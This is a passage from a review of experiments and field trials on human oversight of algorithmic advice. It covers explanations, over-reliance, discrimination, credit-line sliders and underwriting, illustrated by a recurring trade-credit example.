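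People who could adjust the model's forecasts also forecast better, mainly because they relied on a model that was better than they were. How much they could adjust the forecasts had little effect on whether they chose to use the model. So control improved the forecasts by getting people to accept the model, not by correcting it. Credit2B's slider for changing a credit line may have some of the same appeal. An unscrupulous firm could exploit this by giving staff a control that does almost nothing, to get them to accept the model without fixing its errors.

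WeBuildAI gave people influence earlier, before the rule was decided. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Someone has to choose a recipient for each donation. A nearby recipient saves the volunteer a long drive, but a distant one may serve poorer people or may have gone weeks without a delivery.

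Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff all helped to build the rule. Each participant either set weights for distance, poverty and other factors directly, or compared pairs of possible recipients so that software could learn the weights. These weights formed a small model of that person's views. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. Recipients receive points by rank, and those with the most points go to the top of the list. The participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count.

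Most participants felt that their model represented them. Compared with the charity's past decisions, the combined rule sent more food to poorer areas without making volunteers drive much further. The process also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been choosing. There was no correct answer to look up for where the food should go, so the participants were deciding what the rule should value. In the wholesaler's case, the finance director, the credit manager and the joinery's owner could use a similar process to decide how cautious the discount should be. They would not learn by voting whether the joinery will pay for its timber, because that is a question of fact.

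## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

The joinery either pays or does not, so a researcher could give the credit manager old orders with known outcomes and count the mistakes. Most experiments on explanations use this method. One group decides alone, a second also sees a model's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. Researchers then count over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong) separately from under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

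Success can mean that people decide better with a model's advice than alone, or that adding an explanation to the advice improves their decisions further. The hardest test is complementarity, which requires the person and the model together to outperform either one alone. Many experiments that report a benefit fail this test.

An explanation can also raise users' accuracy without helping them catch the model's errors. When a model is right more often than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will make them more accurate, even a persuasive explanation with no content. To show that an explanation helps people catch errors, researchers have to report what people did in the cases where the model was wrong.

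### Reading the model and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations help people catch a model's errors, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw these amounts, a very simple modular explanation, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but all participants saw the same apartments and predictions.

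In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box, although most would have done better by copying the model.

The last apartment tested whether people would correct a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the $350,000 on their screens corrected the price *less* than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

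The other two experiments suggest why. When participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the clear model and the black box almost disappeared. The researchers suspect that information overload makes people who study the model's numbers pay less attention to the apartment.

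The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, and the result depends mainly on one invented apartment. A credit manager might notice an unusual customer sooner than the participants noticed an unusual apartment. Still, the participants could read the faulty part of the model and did not connect it with the apartment they were judging. A note reading "few of our customers look like this one" might help the manager more than a list of the model's parts would.

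*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used tasks at which people and the model were about equally good, which left room for a team to beat both. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. The model's advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

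*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Its 199 participants swapped ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

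A third possible reason people over-rely on AI is that checking its answers is often not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI that sometimes pointed to the wrong exit. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. They made little difference when people could solve the maze almost as quickly themselves. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer paid more.

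### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse by about 0.23 standard deviations, although people with AI did better than people working alone.

The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, such as deciding whether a review is fake. Results were better in tasks where people created something, such as a text. Human-AI combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. The AI's explanations made no significant difference.

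This average covers very different tasks and kinds of explanation, so it is a poor guide to any particular one. For example, the effects of an explanation that helps people in a maze task and one that distracts them in an apartment task could average to zero.

### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) proposes that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI draws its route through a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it hits a wall. If a model shows how much each bathroom adds to its price for an apartment, people can see how it reached the price, but they can't tell from that whether the apartment would sell for that much.

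*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the best results for explanations. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect. All of them saw an AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless board. Half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the AI suspected a defect. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. They also followed 98.6% of its correct predictions, compared with 93.5%, and took no longer.

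In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on images with a lesion and on images without one) from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's errors, compared with 57.7% for those without heatmaps. Their accuracy improved because they accepted the AI's correct predictions more often.

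The published rates can be turned into approximate numbers of errors per person:

| | Circuit boards (200 images) | Chest X-rays (50 images) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5 | 5 |
| Person with score | 13 | 14.5 |
| Person with score and heatmap | 3 | 10.5 |

The factory workers with heatmaps made fewer errors than the AI, which is rare in this literature. The radiologists made about twice as many errors as the AI, even with heatmaps. They missed fewer lesions (0.7 on average, against the AI's two) but raised about seven more false alarms than the AI. Involving them was therefore worthwhile only if missing a lesion is at least five times as bad as a false alarm, which many doctors would probably accept.

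The table also shows how little evidence there is about error-catching. In each experiment the AI was wrong on only five images, so the rates at which people overruled its errors depend on those five. Nobody worked without the AI, so neither experiment shows whether it helped.

Ease of verification could explain the difference between the factory and the hospital. A worker can look at the marked spot, compare it with the faultless board and see that a component is missing. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the workers' 7.7. A radiologist who looks at the marked part of a lung still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion, which is the hard part of the job. The factory and hospital tasks also differed in other ways, including the quality of the AI, so the comparison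 supports this account but doesn't prove it.

Trade credit predictions are at least as hard to check as the X-rays, because nobody can look at next month's payment. But the credit manager can verify some parts of a modular explanation. A phone call would establish whether the debt in the joinery's file belongs to the joinery, though not whether debt should add 0.6 to the log-odds of default. On this account, a modular explanation should help people find wrong records much more than wrong weights. None of these experiments tested whether people would find a false record planted in a file.

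### When the explanation shows discrimination

Some faults need no verification because they are visible in the explanation itself. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied one such fault for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Their participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

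First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for work, and decided how much of an investment to return to a lender, which stood for repaying a loan. The professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had worked or repaid. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

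Both AI groups saw an explanation that graded each of the applicant's attributes, such as age, education and income, from two minuses to two pluses, with an overall grade underneath. With the generic AI, the gender row might show two pluses for a man and two minuses for a woman. The researchers also told the generic AI group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals gave the discriminatory advice as much weight as the fair advice, but neither influenced them much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals leaned slightly towards women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic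 AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. It provides less evidence about explanations because no group had an AI without the grades, so the grades may have helped a little, done nothing or made things worse. It does show that professionals can have a discriminatory part of a model on the screen, with a warning, and still not discount it.

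Money may be one reason the professionals tolerated the bias. The generic models predicted the applicants' results more accurately than the fair ones (about 91–92% against 84.5%, on the data the researchers used to build them), so a professional who wanted to earn more had a motive to accept their recommendations. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, these overseers had epistemic access but perhaps not fitting intentions, and a clearer explanation would not have changed their intentions.

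The participants also could not remove the gender grade and see a new total. The researchers in effect removed it for the other group, whose fair AI was trained without gender and nationality. For gender, changing the model once worked better than expecting 477 people to correct for it case by case.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its 48 American participants decided whether to grant parole to people with real criminal histories but altered identities. They did this under three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, but the gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates shrank from 26.6 percentage points to 11.1, and the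 gap between men and women shrank similarly.

The number of decisions may explain this. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and the researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction. The eight decisions made alone included only four candidates from each group, so someone who treats everyone alike will often get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. The last row of this table gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

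| | Alone (8 decisions) | With advice (16) | With advice and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Reported gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as those reported, and those gaps would shrink in much the same way. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but the published averages provide little evidence that the charts caused the gaps.

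Their participants could not have used the charts to catch errors, because the researchers generated the bias figures at random and made the advice right exactly half the time. Neither contained any information about the candidate. Accuracy did improve on one measure, the share of parole refusals that were correct, which rose from 45% to 63%. But this measure is unreliable over eight decisions, because a participant who refuses nobody has no refusals to score.

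### How experts misweigh advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* examines how experts use a probability alone, without a heatmap or chart. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The researchers treated the majority view of five senior specialists, based on their average estimate, as the correct diagnosis.

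The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved about 18% of the way towards them, but on average became no more accurate. Confident predictions that a disease was absent made them more accurate, while uncertain predictions made them less accurate. Access to clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the model lacked, but they combined it badly with the model's predictions.

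To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the radiologists' estimates:

$$\text{log-odds with advice} = b \times \text{evidence from the AI} + d \times \text{log-odds without advice}$$

Someone who correctly combines their own opinion with the AI's prediction has $b = d = 1$ and counts only the new information in the prediction. The radiologists instead gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion ($b < d$). They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read.

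The second mistake does more damage. Suppose the credit manager starts with a 20% chance that a customer will default, which is odds of 1 to 4. Several late invoices triple the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. The model's output is based on the same invoices and also implies a tripling of the odds. This adds no new information, so the manager should stay at 43%. Counting the invoices twice gives odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. Even a manager who gives the model only half weight ($b = 0.5$) reaches about 57%, and refuses a customer who is more likely than not to pay.

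Agarwal and colleagues prove that if people's only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its advice would never make a decision worse, because people would move in the right direction but not far enough. Given both mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and that few should go to a radiologist who does see it.

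This experiment did not test explanations, because the radiologists saw none. It does suggest that modular explanations could help people avoid counting the same information twice, a use that has little to do with catching errors. A manager who sees "late payments: minus 14" knows that the model has already counted the invoices. But the apartment experiments give reason to doubt that people would then count them only once.

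Giving fact-checkers AI has also had disappointing results, according to *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), an interview with Moehring. The underlying study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), found that people gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident.

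### Whether better advice makes people lazy

Athey and colleagues' model, described earlier, predicts that a better AI will make people work less. Dell'Acqua developed a simpler model of the same problem in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested it on recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. An AI gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1, which follows the density $a s^{a-1}$ for good candidates and $a(1-s)^{a-1}$ for bad ones. A larger $a$ means a more precise AI. The recruiter can also examine the candidate and always get the answer right, at a cost $C$, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. It is worth doing so only when the AI leaves enough doubt, that is, when the probability that the candidate is good lies between $C$ and $1-C$. If half the candidates are good, the share of decisions that turn out wrong is

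$$\left(\frac{1}{1+r}\right)^{a}, \qquad r = \left(\frac{1-C}{C}\right)^{1/(a-1)}$$

If the cost of examining a candidate is 0.1, replacing an AI that is right 75% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time raises the recruiter's error rate from 1.0% to 1.6%, because the recruiter skips examinations that would have caught the better AI's mistakes. If the cost is 0.3, the same change lowers the error rate from 9.0% to 7.1%, because the recruiter was already skipping many examinations. The model shows that better advice can increase errors, but not that it usually does. It also assumes that a careful recruiter never makes a mistake.

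Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability, which a test had measured. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and those with an AI knew its accuracy level. The main results cover the last 32 applications judged by each of the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

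| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | about 75.5% | about 74.5% | about 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | about 30 | about 19 | about 19 |

The paper's main claim is that recruiters did better with the worse AI. They made correct decisions one percentage point more often with it, a difference that could easily be chance ($p$ about 0.5). The difference is clearer on a second measure, which gives more credit for confident correct answers, but it is still borderline ($p$ between 0.05 and 0.06).

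The result on effort is much firmer. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer. "Falling asleep" therefore describes the result poorly, since the weaker AI seems to have made people more careful, rather than the stronger AI making them careless. More experienced recruiters accounted for much of both the extra time and the weaker AI's benefit.

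Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, points out that recruiters who used an AI with 85% accuracy made the right decision only 74% of the time. If anything, they were too vigilant, and would have done far better by copying the AI. They also rejected about 15% of the near-perfect AI's recommendations. Collins adds that the instructions described the two imperfect AIs in different words. They said the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected the recruiters' effort as much as the quality of the AI did. If so, a firm could keep its staff alert by describing a good model's faults more bluntly, without having to buy a worse model.

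### What an hour at a screen leaves out

The stakes in these experiments were low. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat $2.50 in their first two experiments, and Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals earned about five euros. Participants did not risk losing a customer or have to justify a refusal to an angry one. Higher stakes might make people more careful, as more money did in the maze experiments. But a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists, so money alone may not correct a mistake that people do not know they are making. At work, fear of blame might also lead people to follow the model or to refuse every doubtful case.

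The length of the task also matters. The Siemens workers inspected 200 boards in at most 35 minutes, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for an hour. The credit manager does the job every week for years, with 7,000 customers and frequent phone calls. Mistakes are also common in experiments, because researchers need enough of them to count. Fourteen per cent of the Siemens images showed a defect, more than the workers would normally see. That may keep people more alert than they would be at work.

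Long practice could also help, if people learn where a model goes wrong. They need feedback to learn this, but Gaudeul and colleagues' interviewees complained that they had none on their own performance or the AI's. A trade lender does get some feedback, because it learns which customers have paid about 60 days after supplying them.

The largest omission from these experiments is private information. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their AI and their professionals the same facts about each applicant. In the interviews, the professionals said they were best at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. Dell'Acqua's recruiters likewise had only a short file and a single ability to judge. The credit manager, who knows from a phone call why the joinery paid late, has an advantage these participants lacked.

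## Field experiments in firms

Trade lenders hold private information about their customers, and Credit2B's files contain some of it. One supplier noted about a borrower, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Another kept an email from a customer who admitted having no cash but promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms. Researchers can't easily give laboratory participants this knowledge. To find out how much it helps, they have to study people who already have it as they make decisions about their own customers.

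Simply comparing firms cannot show whether letting credit managers overrule the score reduces unpaid invoices. Suppliers that allow it may have fewer unpaid invoices because of their managers' judgement, but they may also have hired better managers, or have safer customers and so less to lose by trusting their staff. If a lottery decides which suppliers get the power to overrule, the two groups should on average be alike in everything else, including things that nobody has measured.

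Researchers running field trials in firms can rarely tell which individual overrides were right, and firms tend to change several things at once, such as the screen and the training. A firm also can't ethically plant bad advice in real customers' files to test whether staff notice it. In most field trials, researchers therefore can't count the errors that workers catch. Senoner and colleagues could do so at Siemens because they used images with known defects.

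### A slider for credit lines

In November 2018, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 428 lenders to two groups. On 30 November, lenders in one group received a slider on their customers' pages that ran from "Conservative" to "Aggressive", with the model's recommended credit line in the middle. An email, a webinar and a banner invited them to move it if they had private information about a customer. The other lenders still saw a fixed recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

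The slider made it easier for lenders to use their own information, though it gave them no new information. Most lenders used Credit2B's recommendation to document each credit approval. Moving the slider changed the figure in the credit report, so a manager could depart from the model's recommendation and still have the paperwork needed for the approval.

The researchers measured the slider's effect by comparing changes over time:

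$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{slider}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no slider}}$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as slow payments in January. Trade credit suits this method because suppliers usually charge no interest and vary only the amount they lend.

Credit2B did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts customers owed. Before the trial, these amounts already differed from the recommended credit lines by about 51% on average in both groups. Afterwards, the gap widened by 18 percentage points more for lenders with the slider. The experiment therefore compares lenders who had some freedom to depart from the model with those who had more, and does not show how the model would have performed alone.

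Lenders with the slider did not measurably change how much they lent in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved credit away from the safest customers towards some with lower scores.

The table shows how their customers then performed over two months, compared with customers of lenders without the slider. The first column is the change in the share of credit that slipped from current to up to 30 days late, which the paper calls default. The second is the change in credit scores from Experian, a separate company whose scores do not use Credit2B's lending data. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

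| Borrowers | Credit going overdue (percentage points) | Experian score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0* | +2.8* |
| Private firms without social media | −17.8* | +3.9* |
| Private firms with social media | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| Public companies | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Less contested customers | −5.1 | +0.5 |
| More contested customers | +24.9 | −0.8 |

More discretion improved the portfolios overall, but the clear gains came from private firms with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. These firms made up about 11% of the private-firm records in the researchers' test of who used the slider. If the joinery is one of them, the credit manager's phone call may be the only source on why it paid late, but if it announces its contracts on LinkedIn, the model may already have much of what the manager knows. Costello and colleagues conclude that such models now partly replace lenders' personal relationships.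 However, the estimate for firms with social media is imprecise and does not rule out a 14-point improvement, so the manager's knowledge may have helped there too.

Other evidence suggests that lenders were using private information. They had recorded a comment about the borrower for 17.9% of the loans where they departed most from the model, compared with 6.2% of the rest. They also made bigger changes for new customers than for existing ones, although they might be expected to know existing customers better. Lenders told the researchers that they investigate new customers closely, while the model has few past transactions to learn from.

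### When the manager also wants the sale

The results were worse for customers with more suppliers than the median, whom lenders had to compete for. Their late payments rose by 25 percentage points relative to the control group, although this is only borderline significant, and they became slightly more likely to end up with a debt collector. Meanwhile, lenders with the slider received more orders. The paper reports a 68% larger increase, but this figure comes from a logarithmic scale and implies that orders nearly doubled relative to the control group. The estimate is imprecise, and any increase from 4% to about 270% would fit the data.

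A lender who wants sales as well as prompt payment might reasonably accept this. Shipping the joinery's order would either earn $4,000 in profit or lose $40,000 of timber, so it is worthwhile if the chance of default is below 9%. If shipping would also win later business worth another $8,000 in profit, the limit rises to 23%. The credit manager could accept the model's risk estimate and still be right to overrule the model, because it was built to predict late payment and does not account for future sales.

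The trial can't show whether the trade-off benefited the lenders. The researchers had only each lender's total orders, so they could not check whether the extra orders came from the contested customers, and they did not measure profit. Some of the orders may also have come at the expense of suppliers in the control group. An order that moves from a control supplier to one with a slider counts twice in the comparison, as a loss for the control group and a gain for the slider group. That part of the benefit would disappear if every supplier had a slider.

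Some of the figures also fit together poorly. The overall improvement in late payment (13 points) is larger than the improvement for less contested customers (5 points), although more contested customers got worse. The Experian scores show the same oddity. This can happen when lenders have different mixes of customers, but it makes the split by competition hard to trust. The researchers had not registered their subgroups in advance. They later had software search for the groups in which the slider mattered most, and it picked out similar borrowers. But that search looked at whose credit changed, and says nothing about who paid. (Costello also sits on Credit2B's advisory board.)

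The lottery makes the average improvement fairly convincing, at least over two months. The idea that discretion helps mainly with opaque customers is plausible but needs another trial.

### Explanations and something to check them against

Lenders with the slider saw no explanation of the score, but two other lending experiments varied whether people saw one. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm under four conditions. They had either limited or rich information, and they either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. They first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision.

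The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, which is rare in laboratory experiments. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of this research, showing the rationale made the collaboration more valuable when evaluators had rich information but less valuable when they had limited information.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they got only more information or only an explanation. When they got both, fewer loans defaulted than under the machine alone. The evaluators connected the new details with others they had overlooked, which sometimes exposed the machine's mistakes. The gap in outcomes between men and women also shrank.

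A likely reason is that people need other information to check an explanation. If the credit manager sees only that "unsteady orders" lowered the joinery's score, the manager has little way to check this. With the order book as well, the manager can see that orders dipped once, when a client went bust.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, evaluators were also better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm if it contradicted itself. To give an invented example, a rationale might count "stable income" in an applicant's favour and "irregular earnings" against them. Evaluators who merely made decisions differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more often, but this brought no benefit.

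In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that the rationale had little effect on how often evaluators disagreed, but made their overrides more selective. Greater selectivity can reduce errors even if the number of overrides stays the same. For example, eight overrides leave the total number of errors unchanged if four correct errors and four create new ones, but reduce it by four if six correct errors and two create new ones. Lu added that the collaboration mainly prevented wrongful refusals, without adding many bad approvals, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

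The two papers share two authors and vary the same two factors, so they are not fully independent evidence. In the first, evaluators working with the algorithm outperformed the algorithm alone in all four conditions, but in the second they did so only when they had both an explanation and extensive information. Different measures of success may explain this. The first paper's measure included both correct approvals and correct refusals, while the second's main result is about the default rate, which evaluators can lower simply by refusing more people.

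The order of events in the first experiment may also have helped, since making people commit to an answer before they see advice reduced over-reliance in the laboratory. A firm that puts the score at the top of every file might not get the same benefit from an explanation.

The information that gives evaluators an advantage can lose its value. Lu's summary describes a later experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model to write theirs. When the share was 15–30%, evaluators approved more good borrowers with no increase in defaults. At 60–75%, the applications sounded too alike to be informative, and evaluators put in less effort and turned away more good borrowers without avoiding more bad ones.

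### When a readable model did worse

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, tested an interpretable model at a fashion company, which MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* identifies as Tapestry. Staff who decide how many of each product to send to each store received recommendations either from this model or from one they could not interpret. The two models performed about equally well. When staff felt very uncertain, they accepted the interpretable model's recommendations less often than the other model's, and they made worse decisions with it.

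The researchers then interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, to find out why. They propose two explanations. In "overconfident troubleshooting", people see how a model reached its answer, overestimate how well they understand the process, and reject good advice. In "social proofing", people facing uncertainty accept a model they can't interpret if respected colleagues helped to develop and test it.

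The poor results are consistent with the first explanation but are only weak evidence for it. When a model is better than its users, anything that makes them reject its recommendations more often is likely to lower performance. Staff might, for instance, have thought the readable model too simple and never tried to troubleshoot it. Looking at which recommendations they rejected could help distinguish these explanations. Overconfident troubleshooters should object mainly where the model's visible reasoning conflicts with their own theory of what sells, while people who simply distrust the model should reject its advice more evenly.

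If the social proofing explanation is correct, the case against readable models is weaker, because staff's trust in the colleagues behind the second model, rather than its unreadability, may have made the difference. Colleagues seem to matter elsewhere too. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a journal's overview of recent research, describes a field experiment in which ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm when other drivers' behaviour contradicted it. To separate the two explanations, a firm could use a single model, show its reasoning to a random half of the staff, and separately randomise which staff are told that colleagues had tested it. Interviews can suggest what to test, but ten decision-makers' accounts of their own motives can't show which explanation is correct.

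The lending experiments may have turned out better because the evaluators had an easier check to make. Anyone can notice that a rationale contradicts itself, but judging a sales model's reasoning requires a sound theory of sales. The same difference could arise within a modular explanation. On seeing "Late payments: minus 14", the credit manager might phone the joinery, which would be useful, or might decide on intuition alone that the right figure is minus 5.

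### Changing what goes into the algorithm

An American chain of car-parts shops let staff adjust the forecasts that its stock algorithm used as inputs, whereas most trials let people accept or replace a model's answer. The journal overview reports that Kesavan and colleagues (2025) found an average profit increase of 4.92% in this large field experiment. Human judgement helped most with products that had high margins, came from large suppliers or had little sales history.

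The last of these resembles the slider result, since people again helped where data were scarce. The arrangement is also closer to steering than the slider was, because the person supplies a fact and leaves the calculation to the algorithm. Someone who knows that a garage chain is about to open nearby can raise the demand forecast and let the algorithm calculate how much to stock, although this doesn't change the algorithm itself.

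The effect of a recommendation also depends on who sees it. Lu's summary describes an experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology company. Buyers who received the AI's recommendations directly put in less effort and costs rose, much as Athey and colleagues' economic model would predict. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder because they faced competition and closer monitoring. For the wholesaler, this would mean letting the credit manager judge the joinery first and giving the score to the finance director, who would ask about any large difference between the two.

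### Replacing the underwriter

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared underwriting by people with underwriting by an algorithm alone. According to *A tale of two intelligences*, a trade-press article in CUInsight, the experiment covered two million applications across 40 states. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. For example, if 100 in every 1,000 loans approved by people defaulted, about 93 would default under the algorithm.

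The underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This undermines the common assumption that machines should handle routine cases and leave the hard ones to people.

It also seems to contradict the slider experiment, in which people were most useful with the borrowers who were hardest to assess. The two results could be reconciled if the applications were hard in different ways. A *complex* application contains many facts to combine, which computers do well. An *opaque* one lacks important facts, which gives an advantage to a person who can find them. A supplier who talks to a customer every week is well placed to do so, while a car-loan underwriter probably knows little beyond the application. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

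A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register planned experiments, is designed to separate what people know from how well they use it. It randomly assigns loan applications to four groups. In the first two, a person and an algorithm receive the same information. In the other two, each also receives information that normally only the other would see.

Incentives may also explain part of the underwriters' poor performance. The algorithm outperformed them by more at cutoffs where their interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, and Chen and colleagues also link such conflicts to less valuable human decisions in a Chinese lender's records. The car-loan experiment supports automation only over unaided underwriting, because no group combined underwriters with the algorithm. An underwriter who could veto only the algorithm's obvious mistakes might have done better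 than the algorithm or an underwriter alone.

### What a banker's approval is worth

A person can also affect whether customers follow the advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. In the first stage, bankers saw a model's investment advice and had the final say. They changed the kind of advice given, but its average quality stayed about the same.

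In the second stage, customers visiting a branch received money to invest and made initial choices. The researchers then randomly gave them the AI's advice, joint advice from the banker and AI, or the same joint advice labelled as coming from a banker alone. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments, and ended up better off. Whether they knew that the banker had used AI made no significant difference.

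This last comparison suggests that customers did not value the *combination* of banker and AI. But the bankers had changed the advice, so customers who followed it more closely may have been responding to its content as well as its source. The researchers could have tested this by labelling the joint advice as AI-only, but they considered hiding the bankers' role ethically risky. In a separate online experiment, they found evidence of emotional trust in the source but no sign that people expected the advice to be better.

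The customers gained because the advice was good. A banker's name might also make people follow bad advice more closely. Green's concern that oversight can legitimise flawed systems therefore applies to customers too, since they may take a person's involvement as a sign of quality even when that person has not improved the advice.

### Admissions officers and two equally good scores

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, asked whether a score influences the person meant to check it. They studied the 2021–22 admissions cycle at a highly selective American university, where officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the predicted chance of admission. Officers used the score to decide what to read first and to avoid overlooking strong candidates, but made the final decisions themselves.

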